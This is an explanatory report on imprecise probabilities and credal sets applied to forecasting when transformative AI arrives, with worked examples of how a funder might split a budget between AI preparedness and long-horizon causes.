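# Imprecise probabilities for the arrival date of transformative AI, and how to divide resources between causes under them

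## What does it mean to hold a set of probabilities about when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study the question closely disagree by decades about when it will arrive. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of the gap arises because the two forecasts are about somewhat different events.

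The standard way to express uncertainty about a date is a single probability distribution, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each year and to "never", with all the numbers adding up to 1. Imprecise probability lets a person hold a set of distributions when the evidence does not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), by Seamus Bradley, traces the worry behind this approach back at least to George Boole in 1854 and lists current uses in statistics, engineering, economics and physics. The choice of model can matter to a funder choosing between causes, because some grants are only worth making if transformative AI comes late, while others do most of their good if it comes early.

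### The event and its date

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because people often talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

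That fixes the size of the event but leaves its boundaries mostly unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about a comparable change. Ord suggests testing whether AI could take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI could easily meet these tests in different years. Ord thinks the concept still works, and compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can tell they are inside even though they cannot name the step at which they entered it.

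The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI first exists, and a "timeline" is a forecast of that date. A vague threshold for what counts as transformative makes the date unclear, but this is a separate problem from imprecise probability. Even with a settled threshold, someone could have no idea whether the chance of crossing it by 2035 is 20% or 70%. The discussion below assumes the threshold is settled.

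Someone with a precise distribution *p* over arrival dates can evaluate any grant by its expected utility. Let *f*(*ω*) be the value of grant *f* if the arrival date is *ω*. The expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by probability:

E_p(*f*) = Σ *p*(*ω*) · *f*(*ω*)

The rule is to choose the grant with the highest total. It requires a number *p*(*ω*) for every date. The case for imprecise probabilities starts from situations where people seem to have no such number.

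### Risk and ambiguity

The best-known example of this kind is the urn in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The reader chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

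| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very frequently prefer red to black and also "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, preferring red to black requires *p*(red) > *p*(black). Preferring "black or yellow" requires *p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow), which simplifies to *p*(black) > *p*(red). The choices also violate the statistician L. J. Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that pays the same under both options should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both options in the first pair and $100 under both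 in the second, so it should not affect either choice.

In both popular bets, the player knows the odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". Such bets carry risk, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known. A bet on black is ambiguous, since its probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for options with known probabilities, such as the bet on red, over ambiguous ones.

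Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment, and reported that several of them, including Savage, wished to keep their choices even after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Many later laboratory subjects have chosen as Ellsberg described, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that suggest the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. It also reports an explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think people treat the unknown proportion as something the other party may have rigged, as a sensible person does when a stranger offers a bet. If that were the whole explanation, we could learn little about AI from the urn, because nobody sets the arrival date to win money from a funder.

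Ellsberg's own account was more general. He thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, and he expected to find it where evidence is scanty or conflicting and where people's expectations differ widely. One of his examples was the results of research and development. The arrival of transformative AI looks like an extreme case of this, but that doesn't settle whether to give up a single probability distribution.

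### Credal sets

Ellsberg also wrote down the player's beliefs as a probability of 1/3 for red, *λ* for yellow, and 2/3 − *λ* for black, where *λ* can be any number between 0 and 2/3. Each value of *λ* gives a different distribution, and the player has no strong reason to prefer any of them. The set of all these distributions is called a credal set, a term that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi.

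In general, let Ω be the set of possible arrival dates, with "never" among them. A credal set *P* is a set of probability distributions over Ω, namely all those that the person does not rule out as a statement of their belief. For any event *X*, such as arrival by the end of 2035, the lower and upper probabilities are the bottom and top of the range that the members of *P* give it:

P_low(*X*) = inf { *p*(*X*) : *p* in *P* }

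P_up(*X*) = sup { *p*(*X*) : *p* in *P* }

Here "inf" and "sup" are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, which are the minimum and maximum whenever those exist. Lower and upper probabilities are related by P_up(*X*) = 1 − P_low(not *X*), so a funder whose lower probability for arrival by the end of 2035 is 0.2 must have an upper probability of 0.8 for no arrival by then. The lower expectation of a grant *f*, E_low(*f*), is its lowest expected utility under any member of *P*, and the upper expectation, E_up(*f*), is its highest.

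In the urn, the bet on red has an expected utility of exactly 1/3, and the bet on black has one anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The bet on "red or yellow" has one anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the bet on "black or yellow" has one of exactly 2/3. Someone who gives extra weight to the lowest value in each range will make the choices that Ellsberg found common. Decision rules determine how much extra weight to give it, if any. Maxmin expected utility, for example, ranks each bet only by its lowest expected utility.

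Betting prices show what these definitions mean in practice. In the formal part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the lower expectation of a gamble is the most a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. A funder with a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7 would buy the ticket for up to 20 cents and sell it for 70 cents or more. At 45 cents they would do neither. Someone with a precise distribution has a single price, and would buy just below it and sell just above it.

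That gap could mean that the funder has a precise probability but cannot identify it by introspection, or that the belief itself is unspecific and even perfect introspection would find only the range. Levi thought that only unspecific belief was of real interest. As the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out, a hidden precise probability cannot make sense of the urn choices, because it would be rational to maximise expected utility with that probability, and no distribution recommends both popular bets. A funder who appeals to a credal set to justify caution about ambiguous options therefore needs to mean that their belief is unspecific, not just hard to introspect.

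### Why the set is usually closed and convex

Most authors add two technical conditions. One is convexity, which means that if a set contains two distributions *p* and *q*, it also contains every weighted average *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*q* with *λ* between 0 and 1. Bradley gives Levi's reason for this condition in the historical part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Someone torn between *p* and *q* might resolve the conflict by adopting one of these averages, so excluding them would prejudge the outcome. On this view, a funder torn between a forecast of early arrival and one of late arrival should also entertain every weighted average of the two.

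A set of distributions is closed if it contains its own limits. Suppose a funder's set includes a distribution for every probability of early arrival above 0.2, but none for 0.2 itself. The lower probability is still 0.2, though no distribution in the set assigns it. If the set is closed, some distribution in it attains each lower expectation, at least when there are finitely many possible dates.

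Requiring the set of probabilities to be closed and convex is mostly harmless. An average of two distributions gives any grant an expected utility between those the two distributions give it, so adding such averages to the set never changes a lower or upper expectation. The set therefore gives the same buying and selling prices with or without them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several different credal sets can produce the same prices. The closed and convex one is the largest of these and a natural representative.

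Requiring the set to be convex can add probabilities that violate a shared judgment of independence. Suppose two forecasters both think that the arrival of transformative AI by 2035 is independent of whether a severe pandemic occurs by then. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events together are then 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the average probability of each event alone is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Under this average, a pandemic is mild evidence for early AI, which neither forecaster believes. Levi's argument does not explain why a resolution of their conflict should be allowed to introduce this dependence.

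### A wide distribution, an interval and a set

A wide distribution, an interval of probabilities and a credal set are different ways of being unsure, and are easily confused. A wide distribution spreads probability over many years. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is very wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead, but it is a single distribution and gives every event an exact probability. A single radioactive atom with a half-life of 30 years is a simpler example. Nobody can predict to within decades when it will decay, but the chance that it decays within nine years is 19%, and a physicist could price any bet on it.

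Imprecision concerns the probabilities themselves, so it can occur even when the range of possible dates is narrow. Someone might be certain that transformative AI will arrive in either 2029 or 2030 but have no view on which, so that their probability for 2029 is anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same contrast with coins. A person who has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin and a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias may both say "0.5" if asked for a single number. The first person's credal set is {0.5}, while the second's is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The length of the interval doesn't measure how little evidence there is, however, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave it as long as it would be with no witnesses.

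An interval for one event, such as "between 20% and 70% by the end of 2035", is only a summary of a credal set. Even a list of intervals for every event can leave out information about the set. The following example uses two invented forecasters and three possible outcomes: arrival by 2035, arrival from 2036 to 2050, and arrival later or never.

| | By 2035 | 2036 to 2050 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
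| Early forecaster | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Late forecaster | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Interval | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Suppose a grant is worth 1 if arrival comes by 2035, 5 if it comes from 2036 to 2050, and 0 otherwise. The early forecaster's expected value is 0.7 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.7. The late forecaster's is 0.2 + 5 × 0.3, which is also 1.7, so every average of the two gives 1.7. A funder whose credal set consists of these two forecasters and their averages can therefore be sure that the grant's expected value is 1.7. A funder who kept only the intervals could not, because the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) also fits them and gives 2.1, while (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) fits them and gives 1.3. The intervals omit the fact that, in this set, a higher probability for the early period always goes with a lower one for the middle period.

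### Why the date matters to a funder

Ord argues that how well a grant does depends on when transformative AI arrives, which is why these probabilities matter for grantmaking. For many purposes, it is better for a plan to produce results before then, because the upheaval is likely to disrupt plans that come to fruition afterwards. But many of the most productive things a person can do, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students, take years, and most of them achieve less in the first three years than quicker options would. For example, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members and, he thinks, thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone.

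The same tension exists in causes that have nothing to do with AI. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (AGI is artificial general intelligence), divides the spending of donors who care mainly about present problems into "fast" and "slow" interventions. Pain relief medicine is fast because it helps at once and has little lasting effect. Better schooling and stronger animal welfare laws are slow because they help somewhat in the first year and continue to help for many years after. The post classes most of the most cost-effective interventions as slow. If transformative AI overturns the conditions that the later benefits depend on, a slow intervention loses much of the value that made it attractive.

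A small example puts this into numbers. A funder has a fixed budget to divide between AI preparedness and a long-horizon programme in another cause. "Early" means that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035, and "late" covers every later date as well as never. One unit of budget produces the following value:

| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI preparedness | 10 | 2 |
| Long-horizon programme | 0 | 8 |

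These values are stipulated for the example and do not come from a study. They reflect the idea that preparedness work does most of its good if transformative AI arrives soon and becomes partly outdated if it does not, while the long-horizon programme needs decades and achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives first. The example also assumes that the two causes can be measured on one scale of value, which is contested, and that returns are linear, so the last unit spent on a programme does as much good as the first.

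Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. A unit of preparedness then has an expected value of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*, and a unit of the long-horizon programme has an expected value of 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 8*p*. The two are equal when 16*p* = 6, so the switching point is *p* = 0.375. Preparedness is the better use of money above this point, and the long-horizon programme is better below it. The switching point is below one half because a unit in the wrong programme forgoes more value if arrival is early (10) than if it is late (6). With linear returns, a funder with a precise distribution only needs to know which side of 0.375 their *p* falls on, and should then put the whole budget into one programme.

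The funder in the example instead has a credal set containing every value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.7 inclusive, with these bounds also stipulated. The values in the table depend only on whether arrival is early or late, so this interval contains everything relevant in the full set of distributions over years. The switching point lies inside the interval, so some of the distributions the funder cannot rule out favour preparedness and others favour the long-horizon programme. Maximising expected utility therefore gives no answer until the funder picks one distribution or adopts a rule for choosing with many.

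## Why not use one very broad distribution instead?

The funder in the two-programme example could avoid the problem by choosing a single, very wide distribution. This seems an honest way to admit ignorance of the date, and the funder could still maximise expected utility. Toby Ord recommends roughly this. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has defended imprecise probabilities in a series of posts, thinks such a distribution leaves out part of the uncertainty.

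### Ord's case for a wide distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some of their peers have a better view. Many individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, and his median is 2030 for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. But his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, and he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, his most likely year. Ord thinks that mixing Kokotajlo's distribution with those of two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable choice. Such a mixture is one member of the convex credal set that the three forecasts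 generate.

Ord then uses his own distribution to plan. He thinks a book needs about five years to have real impact, and he used to believe there was no longer time to write another one. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. He adds that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick work and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

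The book calculation doesn't need an exact probability. If the chance of arrival within five years were anywhere from 10% to 40%, the book would keep between 60% and 90% of its value, and many authors would make the same decision throughout that range.

The two-programme example is more sensitive to the exact probability. Ord wrote in March 2026, so his figures put 20% of the probability before about March 2031 and 50% before some point in 2038. A straight line between those points gives roughly 0.4 for arrival by the end of 2035. At 0.4, a unit of AI preparedness has an expected value of 5.2 and a unit of the long-horizon programme has 4.8, so with linear returns the whole budget goes to preparedness. At 0.36, the values are 4.88 and 5.12, and the whole budget goes to the long-horizon programme. The width of the distribution doesn't help with this choice, because the probability after 2035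 could be spread over ten years or a thousand without changing the answer.

### Why width may not be enough

DiGiovanni made his case in discussions of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario came with a quantitative timelines forecast, which the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In the comments on that critique, DiGiovanni asked Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, why he used precise distributions for quantities he had partly estimated by intuition.

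DiGiovanni's worry is about where to centre a distribution. In a related exchange, he imagined a modeller who needs a median for some quantity. A median of 40 feels right, but so does 50. The modeller either has no reason to favour one of them or has reasons on both sides and cannot tell which are stronger. DiGiovanni would keep 40, 50 and everything in between. Widening the distribution does not achieve this, because the modeller still has to choose a median for it.

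He does not think every choice of numbers is like this. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as the median date for artificial general intelligence, he would reject 2060 because AI seems to be progressing too fast. He trusts that intuition only because he has read a lot of timelines research, and he says a newcomer with the same feeling would not be entitled to rely on it.

One commenter objected that someone who will not state a median does not have probabilities at all, just as a range of numbers is not a number. The objection is correct about terminology, since a set of probability distributions is not a probability distribution. But each distribution in the set has a median. If those medians run from 2033 to 2045, the person holding the set has rejected a median of 2060 and is committed to many bets. DiGiovanni worried that readers would confuse his position with the much stronger claim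 that nobody can call any outcome more likely than any other.

Lifland defended the published model partly for its transparency. In his reply to titotal, he said that even if the modelling was flawed, readers could see where the estimates came from and critics could find the flaws. DiGiovanni agreed that the structure was worth publishing, but thought that if the beliefs behind a model ought to be imprecise, the transparent thing is to report imprecise numbers. This seems right, since a reader who sees a median of 2030 cannot tell whether the forecaster had any reason to prefer it to 2033. But a published precise model lets readers change the inputs themselves, as titotal did.

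The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended precise probabilities in the same comments. He thinks that maximising expected value with them is roughly the right ideal, and that people who act on intervals will usually achieve less expected value than people who act on their best estimates. He also thinks that an interval meant to contain every plausible belief would run nearly all the way from 0 to 1.

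DiGiovanni answered that if the evidence gives no reason to pick one number over its neighbours, any pick is arbitrary and beliefs should reflect that. He said his argument was never about performance. Calculating expected value also requires a distribution, so Greenblatt's point about it will not persuade someone who denies having one, unless he can support it with a record of decisions that turned out well. Greenblatt's point about length is harder to answer, because "every distribution I cannot rule out" is a vague instruction, and a cautious person could keep adding distributions until the set was useless.

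### Resilience as a substitute for a set

People who prefer precise probabilities say that a probability based on little evidence is exact but not resilient, meaning that new evidence or further thought would easily change it. Gregory Lewis develops this idea in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, in reply to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, who use credal sets to describe our ignorance of the long-run effects of charitable donations.

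The coins from the previous section show the difference. Suppose two people both start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is then (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first person has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses and gives 51/102, or 1/2. The second has seen no tosses and also gives 1/2. If both then see three heads in a row, the first moves to 54/105, about 0.51, and the second moves to 4/5. So only the first person's probability was resilient, although both people had a single exact probability throughout.

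Lewis thinks that fragility should affect what people investigate. When a decision depends on a fragile probability, it can be better to spend time improving the estimate than to act on it at once. The two-programme example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose the funder's probability of early arrival is 0.4, and a study would move it to either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. Without the study, the funder buys preparedness and expects 5.2 per unit. With the study, they would buy the long-horizon programme in the first case, for 6.4, and preparedness in the second, for 6.8. The average is 6.6, so the study would be worth up to about a fifth of the budget. If the 0.4 were resilient and the same study could only move it to 0.38 or 0.42, the funder would buy preparedness either way and the study would be worth nothing. (These figures are also stipulated.)

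So a precise funder can treat a well-supported 0.4 very differently from a guess of 0.4, which removes one common reason for adopting a set of probabilities. But the difference disappears once there is nothing left to investigate. Lewis says that if he had only a few minutes to think, he should go with his best guess. Funders may usually be in a similar position on the arrival date, since Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are about to happen. A funder who has to spend the money this year and knows of no useful study should act the same way on a guess of 0.4 as on a well-supported 0.4.

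### What suspended judgement adds

A credal set allows a funder to suspend judgement between two programmes, which is different from thinking them equally good. To see the difference, suppose a donor offers support that makes each unit spent on the long-horizon programme produce 0.5 more value, whatever the arrival date. For the funder with a precise probability of 0.4, the long-horizon programme rises from 4.8 to 5.3, above preparedness at 5.2, so the funder moves the whole budget to it. A funder who thought the programmes exactly equal would also switch, however small the bonus.

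The advantage of preparedness over the long-horizon programme is 16*p* − 6 per unit. For the funder whose probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.7, this is between −2.8 and 5.2. The bonus lowers the range to between −3.3 and 4.7, so which programme is better still depends on the distribution, and the funder still has no settled preference. Many people would react this way to a hard choice between causes, and no single probability, however fragile, reproduces that reaction.

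Lewis regards this as a defect, because a single distribution in the set can block a comparison even if all the others agree. He also doubts that people really have no view about which members of their set are more reasonable. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7, but he would also have a rough impression that one of these is more sensible. He would rather turn such impressions into weights, even imperfect ones, and average the distributions than discard the impressions. DiGiovanni thinks that choosing weights raises the same problem as the original estimate, because there can be reasons for one set of weights and reasons for another. They mostly disagree about whether a rough impression of plausibility is enough to justify a particular weight.

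Using a single probability does little harm when the doubt is small. If the funder acts on 0.4 and better judgement would have led to 0.36, the mistake loses 0.24 per unit out of about 5, and suspending judgement over it seems excessive. If better judgement would have led to 0.2, the mistake loses 2.8 out of 6.4. The case for using a set of probabilities therefore depends on the funder being unable to choose between probabilities that are far apart. Different methods of forecasting AI can produce gaps that large from the same data.

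### Building a set from a timeline model

*AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. This is a narrower milestone than transformative AI. One of the forecast's two methods extended a trend in "time horizons" measured by the research organisation METR. An 80% time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters estimated how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder and projected when AI would reach it.

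The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at a constant rate, and about 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As titotal worked out, the second assumption implies this formula for the horizon *H* after time *t*, before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research:

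H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the time taken by the first doubling, and α is the fraction by which each doubling gets shorter. The central estimates were 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 0.1. The doubling times then add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Changing H₀ does not move this date, so a model that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon at the same time. Although the date depends on α, the original version treated α as known exactly. Lifland's update gave it a range.

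METR's data contained only 11 points, so very different curves could fit it. Two three-parameter curves fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique ends with six curves, each with a plausible argument for which data to trust. The dates below are for the horizons the two forecasters required, 1.5 months for Nikola and 10 years for Lifland.

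| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Nikola's central estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

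The physicist endorsed none of these curves and did not think them equally likely. Mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder, so a funder today could drop the first curve. The rest still cover a very wide range. A later version of the model has the same sensitivity. The commenter Vasco Grilo found that setting one parameter so that the horizon grows exponentially with effective training compute delayed the predicted arrival of its "automated coder" to 2042.

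Lifland conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it, though he found the gradual alternative less plausible than his own curve. Lewis suggested that anyone taking the modelling approach should use a wide ensemble, including models in which progress stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. Both suggestions still produce a single distribution, because the forecaster assigns weights to the curves or models and averages them.

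A forecaster builds a credal set by keeping a range of values for each input that the evidence does not settle. Each allowed combination of inputs gives one distribution over dates, and the set contains all these distributions and their averages. The inputs can include the weights on the curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast curves give a 0.7 probability of early arrival and slow curves give 0.2. With weight *w* on the fast curves, the overall probability is 0.2 + 0.5*w*. A precise forecaster who sets *w* at 0.4 gets a probability of 0.4. A forecaster who can only narrow *w* to between 0.2 and 0.6 gets a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5, which includes the switching point of 0.375.

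This method shows where the imprecision comes from, so if new data settled the shape of the curve, the funder would know which part of the set to remove. But it only captures uncertainty about factors the model includes. The critique lists many influences that the *AI 2027* model left out, such as regulation and the supply of data, and varying the included parameters doesn't account for them.

### Adding a fixed amount of doubt

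Another method allows for unknown errors without describing them. Statisticians call it epsilon-contamination. The funder starts with a best-guess distribution *p*₀ and a number *ε* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the total probability that they are not willing to place according to *p*₀. The credal set is then

P = { (1 − *ε*)*p*₀ + *εq* : *q* is any distribution over arrival dates }

Each distribution in the set is a mixture that gives weight 1 − *ε* to the best guess *p*₀ and weight *ε* to an arbitrary distribution *q*. For any event that is neither certain nor impossible, the lower probability comes from a *q* that gives the event probability 0, and the upper probability comes from a *q* that gives it probability 1. If *p*₀ = 0.4 for early arrival and *ε* = 0.2, the lower probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the upper probability is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52.

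| *ε* | Probability of early arrival | Contains 0.375? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.38 to 0.43 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.36 to 0.46 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 | Yes |

The last row is the interval from the two-programme example, so that funder in effect withholds half of their probability from a best guess of 0.4. Much less doubt would be enough to make the programmes incomparable. The lower end of the interval falls to 0.375 when (1 − *ε*) × 0.4 = 0.375, which gives *ε* = 0.0625. So a funder who trusts their best guess for 93% of the probability already has some distributions in their set that favour one programme and some that favour the other. If the best guess were 0.7, *ε* would have to reach about 0.46 before this happened.

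The method also partly answers Greenblatt, because a funder can admit that their forecast may be badly wrong without letting the interval run from 0 to 1. With *ε* = 0.2, the medians in the set lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the best guess, so the funder considers many medians and rejects many others, as DiGiovanni wanted. However, the arbitrary part *q* can be absurd, such as a distribution that puts all its probability on a single day next week. A funder could require *q* to give early arrival a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, which would narrow the interval to between 0.34 and 0.48, but they would then have to justify those two bounds as well.

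The formula doesn't specify who should choose *ε* or how. The funder could base it on the spread of expert forecasts, or on how often similar forecasts have failed, but either approach takes further judgement. The choice matters most near 0.0625, where a slight change in *ε* determines whether the funder gets a clear answer. Lewis makes this complaint about sets in general, arguing that people have only a vague idea of which set describes their uncertainty and that two equally reasonable sets can lead to different decisions.

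Being imprecise about *ε* as well gives the funder a longer interval with ends as exact as before. If they allow any value from 0.1 to 0.3, the combined set is just the set for 0.3, which runs from 0.28 to 0.58, because the set for a larger *ε* contains the set for every smaller one. Lewis points out that the choice of set seems to call for an imprecise answer for the same reasons as the original question. He calls this something of a cheap shot and accepts that precise distributions face a similar problem, but he thinks it is smaller for them because averaging dilutes an outlier. If a funder with a probability of 0.4 gives 2% weight to a forecaster who says 0.05, their probability falls only to 0.393. If they add that forecast to their credal set instead, their lower probability falls to 0.05.

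The endpoints of a set therefore bring back some false precision, but the harm depends on how the funder uses them. With an interval from 0.32 to 0.52, the funder only needs to know that 0.375 lies inside it to conclude that their beliefs do not settle the choice. Either endpoint could move by 0.05 without changing that conclusion, whereas a funder using a single probability of 0.4 would make the opposite choice if it fell by 0.03. Exact endpoints matter much more if the funder ranks programmes by their lowest expected value, which is calculated directly from one end of the interval.

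## Does disagreement among forecasters justify a set?

A funder could take the endpoints of a credal set from the forecasters. If careful people give probabilities of early arrival ranging from 0.2 to 0.7, and the funder cannot tell who is right, the funder could adopt the whole range. This seems more honest than picking a number inside it, but published forecasts are often about different events, and there are established ways to combine forecasts of the same event into one probability.

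### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts in the table below all appeared in 2026, and none of them is about transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The AI Futures Project published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August. AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which came out in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, gives the median for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave his date in October, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's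 Soon'* (2026). In late November, Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability from 50% to 65%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, median expert | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
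| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can automate every occupation | Median 2098 |
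| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | AGI, with no definition given | 65% by 2028 |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% probability of that gives about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, rather than 50%. The panel's 25% probability of arrival by 2039 rests on the same assumption and becomes 20%. After the same adjustment, linear interpolation between the panel's published points puts even odds at about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

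The AI Futures forecasters assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A funder has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a funder gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that would delay Halstead's milestone beyond January 2035, Halstead's 80% becomes 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. Two people who accept his forecast could therefore still disagree about the date because they disagree about how likely governments are to intervene.

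Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic and pessimistic projections have moved closer together, but they give no figures, and elsewhere in the same review they describe timelines ranging from months to decades. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised. A small survey from October 2026 also shows little sign of a consensus forming. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could build one.

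### Different dates or different events

Some of the spread would vanish if everyone forecast the same event. In July, Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, a four-year gap that comes from the different criteria. A forecast with no criteria is worse, because a funder cannot use it and there is no clear way to score it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the complaint about scoring against the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI, to be scored a year later.

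Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists from the date it is widely used and the date it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Transformative AI, as defined at the start of this report, is the kind of event the economist is forecasting, so a funder has to add a delay to most of the forecasts in the table. The length of that delay is disputed. Productivity in US manufacturing lagged two to four decades behind the adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

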